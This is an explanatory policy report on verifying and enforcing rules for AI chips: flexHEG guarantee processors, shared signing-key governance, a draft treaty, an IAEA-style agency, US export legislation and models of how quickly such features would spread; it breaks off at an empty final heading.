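Shared signing keys would prevent the United States from unilaterally switching off an ally's chips. Some researchers would extend this arrangement to rivals, so that the United States, China and other states approved the rules for AI chips together and none could change them alone. As of early December 2026, no such regime exists. The proposals consist of a technical design called flexHEG, at least one draft treaty, and plans for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. FlexHEG's designers still list unsolved engineering problems.

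### Inside a flexHEG device

The researcher David Dalrymple first conceived of FlexHEG as a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without revealing its location or owner to any authority. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), including Dalrymple, judge that version infeasible for now and describe a looser one.

The device has two main parts besides the AI chip. A guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything outside it, where it can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of these devices, under a rule that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations:

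1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs. It attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result that it passes on.
2. The next processor adds its own count to the receipts it has received, so each result carries a record of all the computing behind it.
3. At the end, the processors combine the receipts into one signed statement that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer can show this to a foreign government without revealing the exact number, the data or the model's design.
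4. If the device enforces the rule as well as reporting on it, the processors block any step that would take the total past the limit.
5. If someone tries to open an enclosure, a separate circuit triggers the tamper response, which erases the device's keys and can also disable the chip.

Unlike a meter on a single chip, the receipts would give the full total for a training run even if a developer spread it over several data centres. They could also prove that no large training run took place at a data centre, provided they account for its whole capacity and none belongs to such a run.

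They cannot show what people do with the results. A chip cannot distinguish a search for software flaws by someone who means to repair them from a search by someone who means to exploit them. A developer could also train several models, each under the limit, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting limits low enough to account for this workaround.

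### Signatures, vetoes and departures

The guarantee processor accepts new rules as firmware updates, but only if the right parties have signed them. Each update has an expiry date, for example three months after its release. An owner who hasn't installed the next update by then can no longer use the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion study, notes that updates can arrive by any channel, so a data centre could stay disconnected from the internet.

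Suppose that the United States, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom each hold one signing key, and an update needs three signatures. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom want to lower the limit on training runs from 10^27 operations to 10^26. Their three signatures are enough, so China and India cannot block the change. Once the old update expires, their chips must run the new rules or stop working.

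To block an update, three of the five states must refuse to sign. In general, if an update needs *k* of *n* signatures, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) A higher threshold makes blocking easier, and so does the loss of a member:

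| Signatures needed | Refusals that block an update | Refusals that block it after one state has stopped signing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 of the other 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 of the other 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | None, because no update can pass |

Suppose China loses the vote and leaves. Its flexHEG chips still check for three valid signatures, so China must keep installing updates that other states have approved or lose the use of those chips within three months. China's key also keeps working on everyone else's chips until the other states remove it. They could do so with an ordinary update, since an update can change how the chips accept later updates.

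A state that depended on imported chips would therefore gain little by leaving. China could have Huawei make chips without a guarantee processor, but replacing its existing chips would take time, during which the other members could respond.

Major states are unlikely to accept a system in which others can outvote them. For instance, three of the five could approve a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in China. Aarne and Petrie therefore concentrate on a small group whose members must all sign each update, which gives each one a veto. The member most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules can be. One member could also refuse every update and let all the world's flexHEG chips lock when the current rules expired.

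To prevent such a lockout, they would let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules. But if two signatures are enough for an extension, two states that have publicly agreed to a stricter limit could secretly extend the old rules in some of their data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this kind of cheating harder, but brings back the danger of a lockout.

### A draft treaty that relies on inspectors

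*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that could start before flexHEG is ready. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Members would track new AI chips from the factory and keep large groups of them in monitored facilities.

Outside those facilities, the treaty would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The US remote-access rule's limit of 757 H100s is 47 times as high. The treaty's limit would leave little room for a secret training run, but it would probably bring many university laboratories and small companies into the system.

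Inspectors would first determine whether the chips in a facility were running existing models or training new ones. Training runs below a set size would need no approval. To check larger runs, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would supplement inspections, and members would restrict research that endangered verification. Members would also use sanctions and visa bans to pressure non-members and, if needed, disrupt the development of superintelligence.

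FlexHEG would replace some of this access with signed statements, which could make an agreement easier to accept for governments that don't want foreigners in their data centres. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to trust the enclosures completely at first. They would keep random inspections and a register of chips, data centres and chip factories, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for secret sites.

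Older chips would need separate treatment under either plan. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a census based on chip makers' records and then adding flexHEG features to some of the chips found. They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, because inspectors or spies would likely notice anyone who collected enough for a large cluster.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) sets out the most detailed of these plans for an institution. He advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argues that restricting these models pushes poorer countries towards unsupervised systems and foreign cloud companies, and that governing the hardware would be safer.

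His global body would negotiate safety standards, certify that chips and developers met them, and audit disputed cases. Regional attestation authorities below it would check the chips' signed statements, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. They would belong to existing organisations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Smaller countries could share experts through consortia modelled on the regional registries that distribute internet addresses.

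The chips would attest to the amount of computing used in training and the model's size and general design. The records would also show whether the developer had completed the required safety tests and what limits it had declared on the model's use. Gomes would start with only three rules, on logging, copying and regular check-ins. A missed report, a credible complaint or a pattern of computing that did not match the declared work would lead to closer scrutiny. A developer that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem. It could then lose its certificate, and in serious cases the body would refer the matter to its members for enforcement.

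Regional authorities would give countries such as Malaysia a part in checks that American officials and companies now control, but few of the chips would be in the authorities' territory. Gomes cites Epoch AI, a research organisation, which estimates that about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters is in the United States and about 15 per cent is in China. Authorities in Africa, South-East Asia and South America would oversee only part of the remaining tenth. They could influence what happened in American and Chinese data centres only through the global body.

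Gomes models that body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. He calls the comparison functional rather than literal, and it fits some of the agency's powers better than others.

IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, monitor it with seals and cameras, and return on a schedule that depends on the type of plant and the quantity of material. They can seek a special inspection if they lack the information they need, and in states that have accepted an additional protocol they can also take environmental samples. Chips are well suited to such accounting because each one can carry a unique key.

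However, uranium in a sealed container is not being used in a bomb, but a chip in its declared rack may be training a forbidden model. Chip inspectors would therefore also need secure meters, which are still at the research stage. They also could not detect a finished training run by swabbing for dust, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Someone could also copy the trained model and take it abroad without moving any chips.

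The IAEA's referral power would be less useful. Its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, but the agency must rely on states to impose export controls. The United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council. Together they have about 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's figures, so referral would work only against states with relatively few chips. If one of the two cheated, the other would more likely respond by abandoning its own limits.

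The founding bargain of the nuclear regime is the hardest part to copy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept the IAEA's safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology, but they kept their weapons and did not have to accept the same inspections. A chip agreement that gave the United States and China similar exemptions would fail to cover most of the chips, so it would have to start by inspecting its strongest members.

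Other states would be rewarded with access to chips or models. With FlexHEG, a developer could place an encrypted model on another state's devices. The recipient could use it privately and permanently but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The United States already offers access to chips through bilateral deals, such as those with the Gulf states, and would need a reason to give a shared agency control over access it can now trade for investment.

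### What companies and governments would gain

Gomes argues that chip makers would prefer one international standard to a different set of requirements in each country. His evidence is that 42 American states introduced AI bills in 2025 and that countries define AI in inconsistent ways. Those differences mostly affect companies that build or use AI systems. Nvidia does not yet face many conflicting demands for features in its chips, because the United States makes most of the rules that affect them. The argument would be stronger if China or the European Union required features of their own.

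He also expects governments to let companies sell verifiable chips more widely. China is the largest closed market for Nvidia's best chips, and licensed sales there recently made up only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. Aarne and Petrie give 5 per cent as an example of what the security parts might add to the cost of a chip. If Nvidia had to absorb that cost on every sale, it would lose more than its recent revenue from sales to China. A fully open Chinese market would be worth far more, but only the US and Chinese governments can open it.

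Governments would gain a way to limit AI development without having to trust their rivals' promises. They could begin with temporary commitments, in which each state locked its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and proved that it had done so. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to test whether such an agreement would last. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side, and the outcome for a side that loses a race, or suffers a catastrophe, a value of 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

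*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1,

where *W* is the value of winning the race, *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds while *p* is below 74 per cent. Keeping *p* that low seems achievable if the other side can detect cheating quickly. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. Two equally matched rivals would each start with a 50 per cent chance of winning, so a small head start would then make cheating worthwhile.

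Assigning a value of zero to losing a race also makes the agreement look more stable than it may be. If a government expected to keep half of the agreement's value after losing, the threshold in the first case would fall from 74 to 61 per cent. Nobody can measure these values, and the two governments could disagree about all of them.

The model also gives a reason to prefer agreements that only report on chips to those that enforce rules. If a state cheats on a reporting agreement, the others can drop their own limits as soon as they find out. Under an enforcement agreement, a state that secretly breaks the locks on its flexHEG chips can build a lead while its rivals' chips remain restricted. Shared control of updates, the most elaborate part of the design, is needed mainly for enforcement, so it may be the part that a stable agreement needs least. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled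 Guarantees* points out that voluntary updates are enough for reporting, because each signed statement identifies the rules the chip was following.

### Control and trust between rivals

The United States would have the most to give up. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Aarne and Petrie concede that slowing down or sharing its technology is a lot to ask of a leading state. They expect governments to agree only if those governments come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons. A veto would protect the United States from rules it disliked, but China would want one too.

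Each side would also have to trust a security device that its rival helped design. People have long suspected the National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, and the flaws would have been hard for an outsider to find. The usual proposal is to publish the whole design and have the designers justify each choice to experts from the other side. This should work fairly well for software and circuit plans. Physical defences are harder to verify, so Aarne and Petrie think rivals may need to develop the enclosure together from the start.

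If the blocs cannot cooperate even that far, each could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a hidden flaw in its own processor to escape the rules. This might double the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. It would also let a bloc shut down the other side's chips by hiding a trigger in its own processor that caused a mismatch.

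Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000, picked at random. If *n* devices contain a backdoor, the chance of testing at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or 63 per cent for 1,000 devices, 10 per cent for 100 and 0.1 per cent for one. Sampling would probably expose an attempt to free a large cluster from the rules. It would be nearly useless against a spy who wanted to steal a powerful model, which might take only one compromised device.

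They would therefore add other safeguards, such as assigning devices to customers at random and keeping a representative of each major bloc in the factory. If TSMC made the processors in Taiwan, this could mean stationing Chinese government inspectors there. Making them elsewhere would avoid that problem, but the blocs would still have to agree on the country.

### Surveillance and political favour

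A control that can limit dangerous AI can also limit other computing. Gomes cites a warning by Vipra that governments could use such controls to monitor and shut down activity they find inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies out of political favour. Vipra expects the uses to expand over time, as they have with other surveillance technologies. A register of who owns each chip would make such misuse easier. Dalrymple's original design needed no register, but the version that Petrie and colleagues consider feasible probably needs one.

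Aarne and Petrie reply that a device that only reports gives governments no new power to coerce, because its owner knows what it is reporting and can refuse. This gives owners some protection in countries where they can challenge the demand in court, but elsewhere a government can order them to comply. Aarne and Petrie would also keep the enforcement features out of personal devices and confine them to specialised AI chips.

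As a further protection, Gomes proposes requiring several parties to sign any order to slow or disable a chip that enforces rules, much as two authorised people must agree before some nuclear weapons can be armed. This would stop one government from misusing the system against foreigners. It would protect a country's own citizens less well if other members saw no reason to object, or traded their signatures for favours elsewhere.

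Public, tamper-evident logs would record every licence and enforcement action. Civil-society groups would have the right to inspect the logs and to challenge decisions before an independent body. The logs would be good evidence of what officials had entered in them, but proving that officials had not secretly signed something else would be much harder. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

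Gomes would also give each mandate an expiry date, so that rules written for one emergency would lapse unless members renewed them. This conflicts with flexHEG's design, in which a chip stops working when its firmware update expires. If member states failed to agree on a renewal, chips could shut down when the restrictions on them were meant to end.

One solution is a permanent set of basic permissions that the chip would return to. For example, these could allow small clusters to run anything and large ones to run models that members had already approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, but warn that it would be very difficult to build because permanent permissions may contain loopholes that nobody could close later.

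Companies also have reason to fear favouritism, because if one firm owned the only approved security processor, its competitors would need its permission to sell. Gomes proposes open standards for attestation but would let companies patent their own ways of meeting them. Rivals could then build compatible parts, though a patent on an essential part could still delay them for years.

### The US–China dialogue and the calls to slow down

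In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

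On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (bdnews24's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, he announced the two sides had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

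As of early December 2026, none of these reported commitments involves verifying chips. FlexHEG would not help much with the military commitment anyway. Aarne and Petrie say a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

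Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each country to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to disclose and probably assign technical staff. Chip verification would need similar staff and much more intrusive access.

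The year's most prominent appeal to slow AI development came from a company, Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Those evaluators could learn things about a training run that no chip can report, such as its purpose. But neither pledge includes verifying chips or binds competitors in China.

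### Paying for the engineering

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the flexHEG study. Building the device would cost much more than the study, but a guarantee processor should be simpler to design than an AI chip, and two open-source security chips, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are suitable starting points. Aarne and Petrie say that such open-source projects usually have few resources and that governments or philanthropists could easily provide more.

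Petrie and colleagues hope that commercial demand will fund many of the early parts. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and cloud customers want proof that nobody can read their data, so both may buy chips with better encryption and attestation. They have less reason to pay for a design that would satisfy both Chinese and American inspectors, or for an enclosure that could withstand an attack by a government laboratory.

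Gomes suggests that development banks or a dedicated fund could subsidise early trials in public services, such as health systems in poorer countries. These trials would show whether regional authorities could handle the checks. They would be a weaker test of the enclosure, since hospitals have little reason to tamper with their own chips.

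## The order in which controls could be adopted

A treaty between the United States and China would need secure meters and enclosures that nobody has built, whereas BIS could begin checking the location of exported chips within months. Most proposals therefore start with something easier and leave the harder controls for later, but they disagree about where to start:

| Starting point | Reasoning | First step | Condition for moving on | Likely point of failure |
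|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | BIS already regulates them, and smuggling is a known problem | Checks for diversion on chips sold abroad | Commerce finds a stronger mechanism appropriate | Commerce never does, or foreign buyers go elsewhere |
| Procurement and data-centre standards | Customers already pay for security | Tamper protection and attestation in government contracts and security standards | A design proves itself in commercial use | There is no technical standard to put in the contract |
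| Controls that work today | They need no new chips | Cloud records, customer checks and inspections | Research produces secure meters and other missing parts | Nobody pays for the research in time |
| Logging | A record does not stop anyone's work | Signed records of large training runs | States trust the records enough to agree on limits | Reliable records need secure meters |
| Capable hardware | New chips take years, but new rules take one update | A guarantee processor in each new chip | Governments agree on rules | Buyers reject a chip whose future rules they cannot know |

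### Exports first

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would first require a check for diversion on exported chips, then study stronger mechanisms and decide whether to require those too. BIS already has the inspectors, the licences and most of the legal authority. The buyers subject to the checks would also be foreign companies, which have less influence in Congress than American ones.

The rule would reach few of the world's chips. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures showing that only about a tenth of the computing power in GPU clusters is outside the United States and China. If new chips are distributed the same way, about a tenth of them would be exported to countries other than these two. Smugglers get their chips from that tenth, so it is a sensible place to start. But BIS would learn little about monitoring the American and Chinese data centres that a treaty would have to cover.

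The plan could easily stop after its first step, because the June 2026 text posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) leaves Commerce free to require nothing stronger. Exporters that had already paid for audits would have good reason to argue that audits were enough. Host countries could also cause delays, because privacy and data-localisation laws can restrict what a data centre may send abroad. The June text tells Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries with such laws.

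Foreign buyers are more likely to stop buying American chips at the second step than at the first. A location check is a small inconvenience, but a meter or an off-switch would give them a serious reason to look for chips without American parts, as satellite buyers looked for satellites without them after 1998. Chinese chips may also be more plentiful by then.

### Procurement and data-centre standards first

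Petrie and colleagues would start with security features that AI companies already want for protecting their models. The main one is confidential computing, which encrypts data and keeps it isolated while the chip works on it. Such systems usually include attestation. In April 2025, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work for jobs that ran on several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation would fix this. Amazon was developing network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

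Petrie and colleagues suggest adapting a network card of this kind as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. Locks, tamper-evident seals, cameras and simple sensors could physically protect early versions. If a sensor detected an intruder, the system would wipe its memory and could also erase the code it needs to start. Commercial use would expose the design's flaws before any government depended on it.

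Governments would then require the design through export conditions, cloud-security standards such as FedRAMP, and their own purchases for high-security work. Petrie and colleagues relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions for approved data centres abroad. That rule has since been withdrawn, so BIS would have to impose the same conditions licence by licence or write a new rule.

Federal purchases are a small part of demand for AI chips, but federal standards for cloud services could affect many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of them sell cloud services to the US government. If they installed the required features in all their data centres, a federal standard would affect a large part of the industry. They could instead install the features only in the data centres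 that serve government customers, which would be cheaper.

The more immediate problem is that nobody has written the standards. Petrie and colleagues say that none exists for tamper protection suited to AI chips. Without one, a purchasing officer can ask for "tamper-resistant" chips but cannot tell whether a supplier has delivered them. The Diffusion Rule's tampering clause had the same weakness. A usable standard would have to state:

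- which attackers the chip must withstand, and for how long;
- how a laboratory would test it;
- how many false alarms are acceptable in a cluster of thousands;
- what the chip does when it detects an attack.

The design depends heavily on which attackers it must resist. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of the small security circuits in James Petrie's off-switch proposal. An attacker can learn a circuit's secrets by measuring its power use, or disrupt it with sudden voltage changes, and defences against both take up space. Writing a standard costs little compared with designing a chip, and all five plans would benefit from it, so this work can start before the order is decided.

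### Controls that work today, with research on the rest

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are for use. Some have two ratings because a simple version is ready and a more secure one is not.

| Rating | Test for the rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud providers' records; identifying AI training in cooperative data centres; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; inspections; refusing cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on reported computing |
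| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Know-your-customer checks; software location checks; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial hardware; identifying training that someone is trying to disguise; limits on cluster size; wider controls on chip factories |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Secure metering; attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG claims; attestation that resists a state; off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
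| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several governments' signatures; networking limits inside the chip |

The ratings describe technical readiness, not accuracy. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but in tests where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Power monitoring is also rated deployable, though Ansari found no published study of how often it mistakes other heavy computing for AI.

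Some of the ratings in Ansari's April 2026 paper are already out of date. Nvidia made its location software generally available in May. In November, BIS in effect required data centres that rent to foreign companies to check their customers, though providers still do not share what they learn with each other.

Ansari would build the controls in three layers. National rules would use cloud records and customer checks. Agreements between pairs of states would add location checks and controls on chipmaking equipment. A treaty would come last, with secure meters and other parts that he expects to take six to eight years or more. Research and early talks on chip registries would continue throughout. He says nuclear governance developed in the same way, from US–Soviet agreements to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The history doesn't fit very well, because that treaty dates from 1968, four years before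 the first US–Soviet agreements to limit strategic weapons.

One of his research priorities is proof of training. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector could then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training and check whether it produces the next saved copy. Existing methods are not provably secure, and nobody has made them work at the scale of the largest models.

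The early layers have gaps that only the later ones would close. According to a RAND analysis cited by Ansari, a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, into 58 pieces of 10^22 operations each, so that no single provider would have seen the whole run. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds.

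The plan's main weakness is funding. A cloud provider that meets its obligations with billing records has no reason to pay for a secure meter, so the first layer of controls would not help finance the third. Governments would have to fund the research for years while the simpler controls appeared to be working.

### Logging before limits

Gomes proposes three starting rules for chips with the necessary features:

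1. Any training run above a set size, well below that of the leading models, must produce a signed record of the computing used and the hardware involved.
2. Models above a higher threshold, roughly today's leading ones, may run only as registered copies on attested hardware.
3. Hardware must confirm its compliance at regular intervals. If it misses a check-in, it loses some of its capability but does not shut down.

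He says these rules would not restrict what anyone builds or how they deploy it, but that is true only of the record of training runs. The second rule limits copying, and the third lets an authority slow down a chip. A foreign buyer who refused offline licensing would probably refuse the third rule for the same reason.

The limit on copying also conflicts with Gomes's wish to keep open-weight models available. If anyone can download a leading model, nobody can keep its copies registered, so the rule could work only for closed models. The technology is also far from ready. Gomes cites Keyfort, a research system that moves a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but only if the program stores no more than 16 kilobytes of data. A leading model can take up a terabyte, more than 60 million times as much.

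A plan that really started with logging would adopt the first rule alone. Cloud providers could sign records based on their existing data, and chips could take over the signing once they had secure meters. The early records would mostly help honest companies prove what they had done, because a dishonest provider could sign a false one. Regulators could still learn from them what a normal training run looks like, which they would need to know before setting limits.

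### Capable hardware before rules

One argument for building guarantee processors before the rules are known is that the hardware takes years to design and install, whereas its owner can load a new rule in a firmware update. Petrie and colleagues would let different parties control the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states. The first chips could therefore leave the owner in charge and report only what the owner chose. Governments could agree on common rules later, perhaps prompted by a serious accident.

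Reaching international agreement could take longer than putting the hardware into wide use. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) count seven years from the first American plan for international control of nuclear material to the speech that began serious talks. Negotiating the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took another three years, and bringing it into force took one more, for a total of 11. Ansari's estimates for chips add up to between five and a half and eight years. If agreement on AI chips also took 11 years, the whole process would take 16 and a half to 19 years if talks began only once the hardware was in wide use, or 11 years if talks and hardware work both started now.

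It is difficult to decide who may change a chip's rules after it leaves the factory. If only the owner controls updates, the owner can refuse any later agreement, and governments will need some other way to compel acceptance. If the maker or the US government controls them, a foreign buyer is paying for a chip that could become more restricted after delivery, and Nvidia's objections to kill switches would apply in full. Limiting the first generation to reporting would reassure buyers, but an agreement that needed enforcement would have to wait for another generation of chips.

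### How quickly a new feature would spread

A feature that only new chips can have will leave the installed base uncovered at first. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, and a share *c* of the new computing power has the feature. If today's total is 1, the total after *t* years is *g*ᵗ, of which *g*ᵗ − 1 is new. Ignoring retirements, the share with the feature is

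*c*(*g*ᵗ − 1) ÷ *g*ᵗ = *c*(1 − *g*⁻ᵗ).

If total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, the computing power that existed at the start will make up 16 per cent of the total after two years. If the controls cover 80 per cent of new computing power, they will then cover 0.8 × (1 − 0.16), or 67 per cent, of the total.

Current estimates give almost the same answer. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and estimates that the total tripled in 2025. If the total was 1 at the start of 2025, then 2 was added that year. Additions growing by 2.5 times a year would be 5 in 2026, 12.5 in 2027 and 31.25 in 2028, bringing the total to 51.75. A feature in 80 per cent of what was added from January 2027 would cover 35 of that total, or 68 per cent, by the end of 2028. If the total grew by only 1.5 times a year, the formula would give 44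 per cent after two years.

The share of computing power with the feature can rise while the amount without it also rises. In the 67 per cent example, the total grows from 1 to 6.25 and the covered part reaches 4.2, which leaves 2.05 without the feature, about twice as much as when the rule began. That coverage would please a regulator who wants to know what most of the industry is doing, but someone looking for chips to use in secret would have more to choose from than before.

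Ansari cites a design time of 18 months to four years, which would delay all of this. The table keeps *g* at 2.5 and *c* at 0.8. The last column assumes that software can immediately add the feature to half of existing computing power and 80 per cent of new computing power.

| Years after the decision | New chips have it at once | After 18 months of design | After four years of design | Software also covers half of the installed base |
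|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 2 | 67% | 29% | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 0% | 79% |
| 6 | 80% | 79% | 67% | 80% |

Software matters most in the first few years. By the fourth year, covering half of the old chips adds only about one percentage point to total coverage, because those chips are by then such a small part of the world's computing power. A slow hardware project makes a much bigger difference, since at this rate of growth the world would have 39 times today's computing power before the first chip that took four years to design went on sale.

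If firms began work at the end of 2026, coverage would reach 67 per cent between mid-2030 and the end of 2032. Ansari allows more time, including four years for deployment alone, which is reasonable because makers rarely add a feature to every product at once. The concentration of chipmaking that makes such rules possible lasts until about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and 2036 in his optimistic one. These dates are not forecasts, but a slow project could run past 2032.

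The covered share can never exceed *c*, the share of new chips the rule applies to, so the rule's scope matters a great deal. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia chips provided over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A feature in all new Nvidia chips, and no others, would cover about 50 per cent in two years. A rule for exports to countries other than China would apply to about a tenth of new chips and cover only 8 per cent in the same period.

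The formula also treats all uncovered chips alike. Owners have to install a software update, which smugglers won't do, so the existing chips that software covers would tend to belong to honest companies. Many of those chips would also get a weaker check, because Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on newer generations.

### Whether a mandate must wait for proven technology

Ansari argues that a law should not depend on technology still in research, because nobody could enforce it and regulators would lose credibility. He wants governments to fund the research first. Petrie and colleagues want governments to create demand for the technology as well, through export rules, security standards and purchasing. Location checks are the best test of Ansari's argument so far, since Congress took up a mandate for them while the industry was still calling them unproven.

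The industry's public doubts were a poor guide to what companies could do. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said the bill's requirements might be infeasible. Yet Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, relaying an MIT Technology Review interview). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but his account is believable because the company had already released software that locates chips.

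The prospect of a mandate probably helped get that software adopted. Cotton introduced his bill in May 2025. Nvidia announced its optional tool that December and made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds while Congress was negotiating the final text. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to offer a monitoring tool.

Other suppliers evidently expect a mandate to create a market. Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology backs the bill. GeoComply, which sells location verification, co-wrote a February 2026 paper urging Congress to pass it.

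Congress has tried to avoid an unenforceable mandate by limiting what Commerce may demand. The House committee's text of March 2026 requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Under this clause, Commerce could not require a secure meter that nobody had built, but it also could not require a better location check that became practical two years later. To require that check, it would have to rely on its separate power over stronger mechanisms.

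The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose between physical and software checks. This choice makes the law enforceable from the start, because an exporter can always send an auditor, but it also means the law would create less demand for new technology. Commerce could restore some of that demand by requiring timed checks for risky buyers.

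Keeping audits as an alternative also has a security benefit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that compulsory location features could introduce vulnerabilities into American chips. A company is more likely to introduce them if it rushes to finish firmware before a deadline, and it has less need to rush if it can use auditors in the meantime.

Audits have to be well designed, though. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could hide evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long, but notes that Commerce could act sooner. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem in its rule.

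A fixed deadline would work much less well for secure meters, which have no working prototype. When the date arrived, Commerce would have to postpone the requirement or accept a poor meter. Research grants alone might produce a good prototype that no company wanted to sell. Congress could instead pass a conditional mandate that took effect, say, three years after a design survived independent attacks. Chip makers would know that a market was coming and would not face an impossible deadline. But they might prefer that no design ever passed, so universities and smaller companies should be able to submit their own.

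### Rules for chips inside the United States

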